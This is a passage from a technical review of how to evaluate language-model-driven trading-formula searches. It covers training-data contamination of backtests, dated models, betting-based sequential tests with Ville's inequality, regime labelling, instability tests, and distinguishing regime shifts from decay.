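*Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* reran a whole search at past dates but sets no rule about the age of the language model, and it calls the remaining risk "soft" for factor discovery. That is reasonable for the risk that the model recalls prices, but the example with 20 families shows that even a little of the model's general knowledge could matter.

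### How much the scores change

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five GPT-4o trading agents on NASDAQ-100 shares over six months in 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and six months in 2024, after it. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024 than in 2021, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

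All five agents did worse, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the agents shared the same language model and market. Two periods with similar market returns can also suit different strategies.

Li and colleagues' more controlled experiment is better evidence that training on the test period inflates results. They trained two smaller language models on data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data included. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data that neither model had trained on, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

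They also tried having the language model write the code for a trading strategy instead of choosing trades, which is closer to formula search. To measure reliance on memory, they altered prices, news and other inputs and counted how many decisions stayed the same. With code writing alone, 62% of decisions for Apple and 67% for Tesla did not change, which was little better than the best rival agents. The full system cut these figures to 31% and 34%, but it used the same measure to choose its strategies, so the lower figures are not independent evidence that it relies less on memory.

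A cleaner comparison uses two versions of one model whose training text ends at different dates. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The models judged whether each of 61,290 news headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and a daily portfolio bought shares with good headlines and shorted those with bad ones. The clean version gave each year's headlines to the model with a cutoff at the end of the previous year, while the contaminated version gave every headline to the latest model. The researchers repeated the comparison with dated models from another team, including a version with extra training in following instructions.

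| Model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Other team's model | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Other team's model, instruction-trained | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Contamination produced a gain of 14% for DatedGPT and 4% for the other team's basic model. Yan and colleagues also split the contaminated judgments into the part that matched the clean ones and the part that differed. The part that differed predicted the next day's returns with a t-statistic of 10.65, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

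The other team found no such gain in a different test. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used their dated models to convert news articles into lists of numbers, from which they built monthly portfolios from 2014 to May 2020. The portfolios had Sharpe ratios close to those from the final model, which had trained on later text, and one dated version did better than its contaminated counterpart. Kelly and colleagues suggest that training on future text may change a model's internal numbers without making them more useful for predicting returns. Another possible reason is that their portfolio weights came from past returns, while the models in the headline test made the judgments themselves, which is closer to proposing a formula.

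These dated models have only 1.3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The much larger models that run formula searches probably retain more of their training text, so contamination could be more serious for them.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of American inflation from ChatGPT before the official figures existed. These forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date, although ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past dates had matched standard benchmarks.

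Contamination doesn't guarantee a good score. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine recent models write strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on 2024. The models' training text almost certainly covered that year, but only one of 38 configurations beat the market's 17.1% return, and only 13 made a profit.

Even so, a good result in such a test is hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a rule that held cash unless shares had recently been rising, and so avoided a fall of about 30% in early 2024. Qian and colleagues report that the rule appeared after earlier attempts had lost money in 2022 and 2023, so Astra may have learned it from the data. But a model whose training text covered the 2024 fall could have written the same rule.

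### Older models and dated models

The simplest solution is to test only on months after the model's training cutoff. Older models leave more of these months. By the end of November 2026, GPT-4o had 38, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of 0.56. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 had only 11, which gives a standard error of 1.04, so the measured ratio would have to be about 2.1 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

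Testing a formula's one-day predictive power takes less time. With an average daily rank-IC of 0.025, 11 months of data would give an expected t-statistic of about 3. But those 11 months may contain only one market regime.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting results from before the model's training cutoff and adding a short later period as a check. A short period has too little statistical power to distinguish skill from memory, so similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that the earlier scores are free of memorization. If there is enough later data to be informative, the results from that period should be the main ones.

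Using an older language model may make formula search only slightly worse. Qu and colleagues compared language models with a bandit, a simple algorithm that submits more formulas from families that have recently done well. The language models found more good formulas than a script that cycled through the families in a fixed order, but in most settings they did about as well as the bandit. A bandit has no training text, so it is also a useful baseline without this kind of contamination.

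Dated models offer a longer clean record. With one model for each year, a walk-forward test can use a model whose training data stops at the end of 2018 to propose formulas for 2019. However, each DatedGPT model takes about 2,000 hours to train on a data-center graphics processor, and dated models are weak. Kelly and colleagues' larger model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 69.2% for a Google model of similar size without a date limit. The dated model followed checkable instructions only 31% of the time, too unreliable for an agent that has to write and revise code.

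Later knowledge can also enter such a model after its main training, because models usually learn to follow instructions from examples that people or newer models wrote. Yan and colleagues therefore built their examples from each year's documents, allowing only words from the source document and a list of neutral connecting words. A modern language model still chose which documents to use, so a little hindsight may remain.

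### Betting on days that have not happened yet

The safest test data are outcomes that have not yet happened when the formula is submitted. Qu and colleagues freeze each formula on the day an agent submits it and score it only on later days. If the agent is working live, neither its training text nor its earlier results can contain those outcomes.

Waiting for new data creates another problem, because researchers watch the results arrive and want to stop as soon as they look good. A worthless formula has a 5% chance of passing an ordinary test at the 5% level on one date fixed in advance, but a much higher chance of passing at least once if someone tests it every day for years.

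Qu and colleagues avoid this with a betting game. Each formula starts with a capital of 1. Every day, the program stakes a fraction λ of that capital on the formula's rank-IC being positive, and the capital changes to

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × rank-IC)

With a stake of 0.8, a rank-IC of 0.10 multiplies the capital by 1.08, and a rank-IC of −0.05 multiplies it by 0.96. The program sets the stake before the day's outcome arrives. If the formula has no predictive power, its expected rank-IC is zero or less, so the expected capital never rises.

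Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. A worthless formula's capital has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped each game as soon as the capital reached 20 would end with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which is impossible because expected capital never rises above 1. The limit applies to all days together, so researchers can check the capital as often as they like.

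Because a search submits hundreds of formulas, Qu and colleagues raise the threshold for admission. They set aside N = 2,000 places in advance, and each submission permanently takes one, even if it fails. The threshold for the k-th admission is N/(kα). With α = 0.05, that is 40,000 for the first admission and 20,000 for the second. If one formula has a capital of 45,000 and another has 25,000, both pass. If the second has only 15,000, its betting test continues.

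This limits the expected share of worthless formulas among those admitted to 5%, whenever the researcher stops. The limit holds even if the agent studies every past verdict before its next proposal, because each new formula's capital still has to come from days after its submission. It also holds if the agent resubmits near-copies, since each copy counts as another submission.

The method needs an adjustment when a formula's good days tend to follow one another. In ten-year simulations with a correlation of 0.4 between consecutive days, the unadjusted bet passed 15.4% of worthless formulas at a nominal 5% level. Qu and colleagues subtract the part of each day's rank-IC that the previous day's value predicts, which reduced the figure to 2.4%. Their proof covers the adjusted values, while the evidence for the original rank-IC comes from simulations.

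The high bar makes the test slow. If a formula's rank-IC has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of its capital grows by about λμ − λ²σ²/2 a day, so the expected wait for the first admission is

days ≈ ln(N/α) / (λμ − λ²σ²/2)

With a stake of 0.8 and σ of 0.12, a formula needs about 546 trading days if its average rank-IC is 0.03, about 930 if it is 0.02, and about 1,434, or more than five years, if it is 0.015. At the same stake, a worthless formula's capital would typically fall to about a tenth of its starting value after 500 days.

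A second bet tests whether a formula decays after admission. It gains when the formula's rank-IC is below 0.015, a minimum that Qu and colleagues set in advance, and the program drops the formula when the evidence of decay is strong enough. In simulations, the program dropped formulas a median of 204 to 322 days after the decay began, depending on how they decayed.

### Ten years of the CSI 500

Qu and colleagues tested the method on CSI 500 data from 2015 to August 2026. Each run of the whole process, which they call a campaign, covered seven to ten years, with four new formulas every 21 trading days. They compared the betting test with three less strict tests. The main experiment used four families: momentum, short-horizon reversal, volatility and liquidity.

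The table shows the average number of false admissions per campaign. A false admission is an admitted formula whose average rank-IC after submission was below 0.015. The third column counts the scripted proposer's admissions whose average rank-IC after submission was negative.

| Judge | Scripted proposer | Scripted proposer, negative rank-IC | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |
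| Ordinary t-test, checked every day | 86.2 | 10.8 | 37.4 |
| Betting test with a bar that falls over time | 105.2 | 32.0 | 43.5 |
| No test, admission after 126 days | 196.0 | 90.8 | 78.0 |

The betting test's false admissions all had a small positive edge, so they were not errors under its guarantee, which covers only formulas with no edge. The test's strictness did not reduce the number of good formulas much. The share of submissions still in use and above the minimum at the end was 0.40, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the looser judges.

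The size of the betting test's advantage depends on how a false admission is defined. The days that decide whether a formula passes also count towards its final average, which favors a test that waits for a long run of good results. When only the days after admission counted, the betting test had 17.6 false admissions with the scripted proposer, and the looser judges had 5 to 11 times as many. When each family's minimum was the rank-IC needed to cover its trading costs, the looser judges had two to three times as many.

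The looser judges are also easy to beat. Qu and colleagues added a more careful judge, which waits 500 trading days, runs one t-test and corrects for the number of formulas. It made 16.4 false admissions with the four families, not many more than the betting test. Much of the betting test's advantage over the looser judges with four families therefore comes from waiting and correcting for the number of tests, which can be done without betting. With nine families, including several whose formulas had small positive edges, the careful judge made 41.4 false admissions, against 9.8 for the betting test.

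### The price of waiting

Good formulas waited a median of about 500 trading days for admission. After trading costs, the portfolio of formulas that passed the betting test had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the portfolio that admitted every formula. The portfolio that admitted every formula did better from every starting year, but the tests from different starting years share most of their data, and each ratio has a standard error of more than 0.3. Qu and colleagues also designed the trading rules after a first look at the results.

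Part of the gap exists because the betting test admitted formulas so late that its portfolio earned nothing from value, quality and growth formulas, which had stopped working by then. The delay did little harm for volatility and liquidity formulas, which kept working.

The test also measured the wrong horizon for some formulas. Momentum had an average one-day rank-IC of only 0.001, so it could hardly ever pass, but it made money when the portfolio held shares for a month or longer. Short-horizon reversal passed quickly, although it was the least useful family after trading costs. The more careful t-test took just as long, but it admitted fewer reversal formulas and a few momentum ones. Its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.59 to 0.65. Qu and colleagues conclude that a test should use the investor's trading horizon.

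### Replaying history is not waiting

The guarantee assumes that whoever proposes a formula knows nothing about the days on which it will be scored. A script that cycles through families meets this condition in historical data, but a language model may not. When a model from 2026 submits a formula in a simulated 2018, its training text may describe the eight years after 2018. Qu and colleagues therefore say that their language-model results show only what happened in a replay, and that the guarantee does not cover them.

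The count of false admissions would not reveal the problem. A formula that a model chose with hindsight would do well on the days after its simulated submission, so it would build up capital, pass the bar and count as a good formula. Hindsight could also explain part of the language model's lower counts under the looser judges. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower counts to the model's use of information about each family and about why earlier formulas had failed.

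They have some evidence that the models' having seen the test data did not have a large effect. All three language models they tested did better than the bandit before 2020 and worse afterwards. A model that had memorized the collapse of the fundamental formulas should have gained most after 2020. They describe this as an interpretation rather than a test.

A replay is safe if it starts after the model's cutoff. The 38 months since GPT-4o's cutoff contain about 800 trading days, which is enough for a formula with a rank-IC of 0.03 to reach the first bar, but not one with 0.02. The researcher would still have to avoid designing the search around what happened in those months. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes live benchmarks, which avoid this problem by asking models only about undecided events. A formula search that started live in December 2026 would first admit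 a formula with a rank-IC of 0.03 in early 2029.

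## Reading results regime by regime

Two formulas can have the same overall score even if one made all its gains in a single good period and the other made small, steady gains. Researchers can tell them apart by dividing the test period into regimes and scoring the formulas separately in each, but only if they set the regime boundaries without looking at the formulas' results.

### Ways to divide a test period

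Calendar years are the simplest division, and nobody can move them to suit a result. But they often mix very different conditions. In 2020, American shares crashed and then recovered to new highs.

Another common division is by market direction. FINSABER, a framework for testing trading agents (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*), classifies a year as bull if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, bear if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. Under this rule, 2022 counts as sideways because the index fell by just under 20%.

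A researcher can also divide days by volatility, for example by whether returns over the past 60 days varied more than usual. The definition of "usual" should come only from earlier data, as with the scaling of predictors.

A statistical switching model, which the economist James Hamilton popularized in 1989, estimates the regimes from the data. It assumes that the market is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own average return and volatility, and that it has a fixed probability of moving between them each day. Suppose daily returns average zero in both a calm and a turbulent state, with a standard deviation of 0.8% in the calm state and 2.5% in the turbulent one, and the model gives a 5% probability that today is turbulent. If the market then falls by 3%, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 90%, because such a fall is extremely rare in the calm state. If it falls by 1.5%, the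 probability rises to 8%.

If a crash follows that 1.5% fall, the model, updated with the later returns, can give a high probability that the turbulent state had already begun. Statisticians call this revised probability smoothed. The filtered probability uses only data up to that day. A backtest that stops trading on days with a high smoothed probability uses future returns. A backtest based on the filtered probability does too if the researcher estimated the two volatilities on the full record.

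### Labels chosen after the results

Suppose a worthless formula has ten years of results. Its yearly Sharpe ratios will be ten random draws with a standard deviation of about 1. On average, the best five will have a mean of 0.74 and the worst five −0.74. A researcher who finds something the good years had in common, such as rising interest rates, can report that the formula works when rates rise. The gap between the two groups is 2.3 standard errors, which would look significant if the researcher had chosen the groups before seeing the results.

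A formula's good years will rarely match one regime description exactly, but a researcher can try many descriptions. Testing ten unrelated ones at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false success. They can therefore defend almost any failed formula by saying that it failed in the wrong regime.

The remedy is to write down the labelling rule, including its thresholds, before scoring the formula. Each additional rule tried counts as another trial. The researcher should also state in advance which regime the formula should do well in, since an unexpected success in the other regime is a new hypothesis that must be tested on new data.

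A rule fixed in advance may still use information from the future. FINSABER's rule labels a year by its full-year return, so nobody can apply it until the year ends. Its labels can describe how a strategy behaved in past bull markets, but an investor cannot follow advice to use a formula only in bull years. A trading rule needs a label that the investor could have calculated on the day, such as volatility up to the previous close.

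### What a pooled score hides

Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, studied a pairs-trading strategy for PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. The two share prices had tended to move together, so the strategy was to bet that any unusually wide gap between them would close. Graziano estimated their normal relation from 2013–2018 data, then tried 901 pairs of thresholds for opening and closing trades.

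In the walk-forward test, each fold chose the thresholds on two years of data and tested them on the next year, starting with $100,000.

| Test year | Trades | Sharpe ratio | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 2.14 | +$13,794 |
| 2021 | 1 | −0.07 | −$391 |
| 2022 | 1 | −0.50 | −$2,796 |

The pooled Sharpe ratio was 0.64, but all of the profit came from 2020, and the other two years lost money.

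This does not prove that the strategy depends on turbulent markets. If its true Sharpe ratio were the same every year, noise alone would produce a gap this large between the best and worst of three years about 15% of the time. That estimate assumes many independent returns, but two of the years had only one trade each, so the test provides very little evidence about 2021 and 2022.

Graziano also chose one pair of thresholds on the whole period from 2018 to 2023. This pair gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 from nine trades. Leaving out February to April 2020 removed only one trade, but the ratio fell to 0.28 and the profit from $16,941 to $5,759. The drop shows how much of the profit came from one event. The lower ratio is not a fairer estimate of the strategy's quality, though, because removing the best three months would lower almost any record, and a strategy that bets on gaps closing should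 earn most when gaps are wide.

From 2023 onwards, with everything fixed, the strategy opened one trade that never reached its closing threshold. It lost $28,131, more than the entire earlier profit. When Graziano re-estimated the relation between the two shares on the new data, its sign had reversed. The two methods that updated the relation continuously also lost money, $27,163 and $32,752.

Researchers can report the results of a formula-search system in the same way. *AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly scores for the strongest formulas its system found. In that system, one language-model agent proposes formulas, another checks the evidence for them, and WorldQuant's BRAIN platform scores them. The score, Fitness, is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of annual return divided by turnover, with turnover below 12.5% counted as 12.5%.

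| What the formula favours | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily shorted shares | 1.02 | 7.08 | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.95 | 2.82 |
| Shares on which insurance against a fall is cheap | 2.76 | 3.77 | 4.96 | 9.92 | 2.39 | 4.73 |
| The same, with extra conditions from option prices | 8.43 | 2.59 | 18.28 | 17.19 | 4.15 | 9.50 |

The last formula's best year scored 7.1 times its worst. For another formula, which combined profit forecasts with social-media sentiment, the ratio was 44.7. Ye and colleagues' checking agent issues a warning when the ratio exceeds five.

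These gaps are larger in Fitness than in the Sharpe ratio. If volatility and turnover stay the same, Fitness is proportional to the Sharpe ratio raised to the power of 1.5, so a 7.1-fold gap in Fitness is a 3.7-fold gap in the Sharpe ratio. Noise can also produce large gaps. Over five years, a formula with a steady true Sharpe ratio of 2 would have a best year of about 3.2 and a worst of about 0.8, a sevenfold gap in Fitness. With a steady ratio of 3.5, the gap would be less than threefold. The last formula had an overall ratio of 3.48, so its variation is larger than noise would normally produce, but a weaker formula could get a warning from noise alone, even if its performance didn't depend on the regime.

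These are also not test results, because the agents chose the formulas by their scores on the same five years. Selection bias therefore affects every column, including the worst year. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that calendar years are only descriptive slices, not independently defined regimes.

### Two longer tests

More folds make it possible to compare regimes, but the comparison can still be weak. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025), in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, tested five handwritten trading patterns on 100 large American shares. A program learned from one year of data which patterns to follow, traded for the next quarter, then moved forward a quarter and repeated the process. This gave 34 test windows between 2015 and 2024.

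The average return was 0.14% a quarter, with a p-value of 0.34, and only 14 of the 34 windows were profitable. A researcher would need about 270 quarters of data, or 68 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level.

Deep and colleagues then split the record into two periods, labelling 2015–2019 low volatility and 2020–2024 high volatility. They reported an average loss of 0.16% a quarter in the first period and an average gain of 0.60% a quarter in the second. They concluded that the patterns need turbulent markets to work, although the difference between the two periods had a p-value of 0.12.

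The paper's results for shorter periods count against that conclusion. The system lost an average of 0.15% a quarter in the first half of 2020, when the market crashed, and 0.70% a quarter in the bear market of 2022, when no window was profitable. It gained from the second half of 2020 through 2021, and again in 2023 and 2024, when the patterns should have been less useful. The reported averages are also inconsistent. Combining the two main periods gives about 0.24% a quarter overall, not the reported 0.14%, and the shorter periods within 2020–2024 average about 0.30%, not the reported 0.60%.

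Even with correct figures, the results under the two labels would be hard to interpret because the label changes only once, at the start of 2020. Anything else that changed around then could explain the difference equally well. A better test would label each quarter by the volatility measured before it began, so that the label could switch back and forth.

FINSABER tests trading agents on data from 2004 to 2024. The agents use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell a share. They do not produce formulas, but short test periods are a problem for them too. Earlier studies had tested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, for six months on five or six shares. For FINSABER, Li and colleagues drew more than 100 shares from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the market. With five shares chosen at random each year, holding them gave a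 Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents did worse even though their language models had probably trained on text about many of the test years.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. They also write that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in bear markets, but by these figures FinAgent did slightly worse than buy-and-hold.

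The bull-market result is stronger than the bear-market result, because 2008 was the only bear year in the test period under the 20% rule. The bear-market column therefore describes one crash, however many shares went into the averages. Three simple strategies had positive Sharpe ratios in all three kinds of year, but with 15 strategies and one bear year, a few could easily have done so by luck.

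FINSABER also includes an apparent example of how fragile a short test can be, but most of the reversal it shows must have come from differences between two separate runs. A six-month test of FinMem on Microsoft shares, ending in April 2023, had reported a return of 23% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.44. A later study, whose test ran two months longer, reported a loss of 22% and a ratio of −1.25. For the extra two months to explain the change, FinMem would have had to lose 37% while Microsoft's shares rose by about 9%. When Li and colleagues reran the original six months, the ratio was 0.79 with GPT-4o and −0.55 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A researcher should therefore repeat a language-model test several times before attributing a change in performance to the market.

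### Tests for unstable performance

Several statistical tests, like Casini's, check for changes in performance without regime labels. Most start from the difference between two forecasts' errors on each date. The Diebold–Mariano test, introduced in 1995, divides the average difference over the whole record by its standard error. If one forecast was better in the first half and equally worse in the second, the average is near zero and the test shows no significant difference.

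Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test in 2010 to deal with this. It slides a window of k dates along the record and calculates for each position

fluctuation statistic = √k × average difference in the window / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for dependence over time. The test then takes the largest value, ignoring its sign. Because this is a search over many windows, the threshold is higher than usual. For a window covering 30% of the record, the statistic must exceed 3.01 at the 5% level, compared with about 1.96 for a single average.

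The same calculation works for a formula's return above a benchmark. In a ten-year record with three-year windows, the annual information ratio in some window would have to reach 3.01/√3, or 1.74, in either direction for the result to be significant. A formula that stopped beating the benchmark and only matched it for three years would have a ratio near zero. A formula that beat the benchmark steadily for all ten years can also pass the threshold, so a significant result does not necessarily mean that performance changed. To tell whether it did, the researcher has to look at how the statistic moves over time.

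The fluctuation test works best for changes that last. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) shows that it can miss very short disturbances, however large. Suppose one difference in a record of T dates has size D and the others are negligible. The average difference is D/T. The standard deviation is about D/√T, so the standard error of the average is also about D/T. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore close to 1 however large D becomes, which is too small to be significant. The fluctuation test has the same weakness because it uses the same estimate of noise.

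Iacone and colleagues consider two alternatives. The S test, for a disturbance on a known date, checks whether the difference on that date is unusually far from the average, compared with the differences on other dates. The MAX procedure, for a disturbance on an unknown date, splits the record into an earlier part, assumed to be stable, and a later part. It signals a disturbance if the largest squared difference falls in the later part. If nothing changed and the later part contains 4 of 80 dates, the chance of a false alarm is 4/80, or 5%.

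The table covers simulated records of 80 dates in which the noise variance of the data behind one of the forecasts quadrupled. It shows how often each of the four methods gave a significant result.

| When the forecast's data became noisier | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 dates | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| Last 20 dates | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| Last date only | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |

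No method did well in every case. When the last date's data were eight times as noisy, the S test detected it 67% of the time and the fluctuation test only 2%.

A shock can hide a clear result. Iacone and colleagues compared professional forecasts of American economic growth with a forecast of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' typical error was 22% of the no-growth forecast's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was a highly significant −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered their relative error to 16%, but the statistic shrank to −1.92, which is not significant at the 5% level.

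Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the evaluation, which makes sense for comparing forecasts in ordinary times. But an investor keeps the gains and losses from such a period, so excluding it could remove the loss that matters most. For a trading formula, it is better to report results with and without the extreme period, as Graziano did for early 2020, and to choose its dates from market data rather than the formula's returns.

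### Regime or decay

A formula that has stopped working may recover when old conditions return, or it may have lost its edge for good, and a single bad spell looks the same in both cases. An investor who expects a recovery will keep the formula, perhaps with less money in it, while one who thinks the edge is gone will drop it.

The best-known measurement of decay is McLean and Pontiff's (2016) study of 97 published predictors of share returns. According to Deep and colleagues, returns were 26% lower after the original sample period and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that originally earned 0.50% a month would therefore earn about 0.37% after the sample period and 0.21% after publication. Selection bias can explain the first fall. Most of the further fall after publication probably came from investors trading on the published findings.

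This evidence is more convincing than one formula's record because the 97 predictors had different publication dates. In any given year, some were already public and others were not, so a bad year for the whole market would have affected both groups. A change of regime is therefore unlikely to explain why returns fell after publication.

If formulas from a single search do worse two years later, a researcher cannot tell whether decay or a new regime is responsible, because the formulas all have the same discovery date. Repeating the search at a series of past dates, as in walk-forward testing, produces formulas with different discovery dates, so the researcher can compare old and new ones in the same year. If all of them do badly, the market has probably changed, but if only the older ones do, decay is more likely.

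With only one record, a researcher could try to estimate the effects of a regime label and of time together, but they are hard to separate if the label changes only once. A label that switches halfway through the record has a 0.87 correlation with a steady trend over time, which doubles the standard error of both estimates compared with unrelated variables. The researcher would need four times as much data to make up for the lost precision.

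Studies of language-model agents often report yearly results to support claims about decay. In *AlphaAgent*, Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025) attribute decay to overfitting and to crowding, in which too many investors use similar formulas. Their system favours simple formulas that differ from known ones and match a stated economic idea. From 2021 to 2024, it had an information ratio of 1.5 on the CSI 500 and 1.05 on the S&P 500, which Tang and colleagues describe as strong resistance to decay. Four years are too few to establish this, because the difference between the ratios for the first two years and the last two has a standard error of about 1. Even a fall from 2 to 1 would be within the noise.

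In *FactorEngine*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write formulas as computer programs, using data up to the end of 2016, and tested them on the CSI 300 from 2017 to 2024. Every method's yearly IC declined to some degree, but the IC of the version that started from ideas in brokers' research reports began to recover after 2021. Lin and colleagues suggest that these formulas adapted better to later market conditions.

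The recovery is evidence against a permanent loss of predictive power, but it was measured on a combined model. Lin and colleagues added their formulas to Alpha158, a standard set of handwritten ones, and retrained the combined model as the test moved forward. The improvement could have come from the new formulas, the old ones or the updated weights. Yearly ICs for each new formula on its own would help separate these explanations.

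A researcher who blames a formula's failure on the regime should be willing to state in advance which conditions should restore the formula's performance, how to recognize them at the time, and what minimum performance to expect. Qu and colleagues' test for decay also uses a preset minimum. If the conditions return and the formula still falls clearly short, the regime explanation has failed. While waiting for those conditions, the researcher can keep scoring the formula without trading it.

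### Rewriting a claim from a three-year holdout

Suppose a company announces: "Our AI-discovered formula achieved a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 out of sample, proving that it works across market conditions."

In this invented test, the company's program tried 20,000 formulas on five years of data. The researchers used the next two years to choose three finalists, then scored all three on a three-year holdout. Before opening the holdout, they had decided to call a year calm if volatility at its start was below the median of the seven years before the holdout, and turbulent otherwise. The winner's Sharpe ratios were 1.9 and 1.5 in the two calm years and −0.1 in the turbulent one, and its returns were equally volatile in all three years.

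The overall ratio is 1.1, with a standard error of 0.58 and a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.2. If all three finalists had been worthless and independent, the best would have reached 1.1 about 8% of the time. The ratio is 1.7 for the calm years, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, and −0.1 for the turbulent year, with an interval from −2.1 to 1.9. The gap between them is 1.8, or 1.5 standard errors. The data therefore don't show that the formula works in all conditions, or that it works only in calm ones.

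A more accurate announcement would be:

> We tried 20,000 formulas on five years of data, used two more years to choose three of them, and tested all three on the following three years. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 before trading costs (95% interval 0 to 2.2). The best of three worthless formulas would do this well about 8% of the time. By a definition we fixed before the test, two of the test years were calm and one was turbulent. The ratio was 1.7 in the calm years (0.3 to 3.1) and −0.1 in the turbulent year (−2.1 to 1.9), and this difference could be due to chance. These intervals do not allow for changes in the formula's true performance from one regime to another. The test included no year when the market fell by 20% or more, and no period after other investors had learned of the formula.

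If the true gap between calm and turbulent years were 1.8, the company would need about five years of results, half from calm periods and half from turbulent ones, to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.
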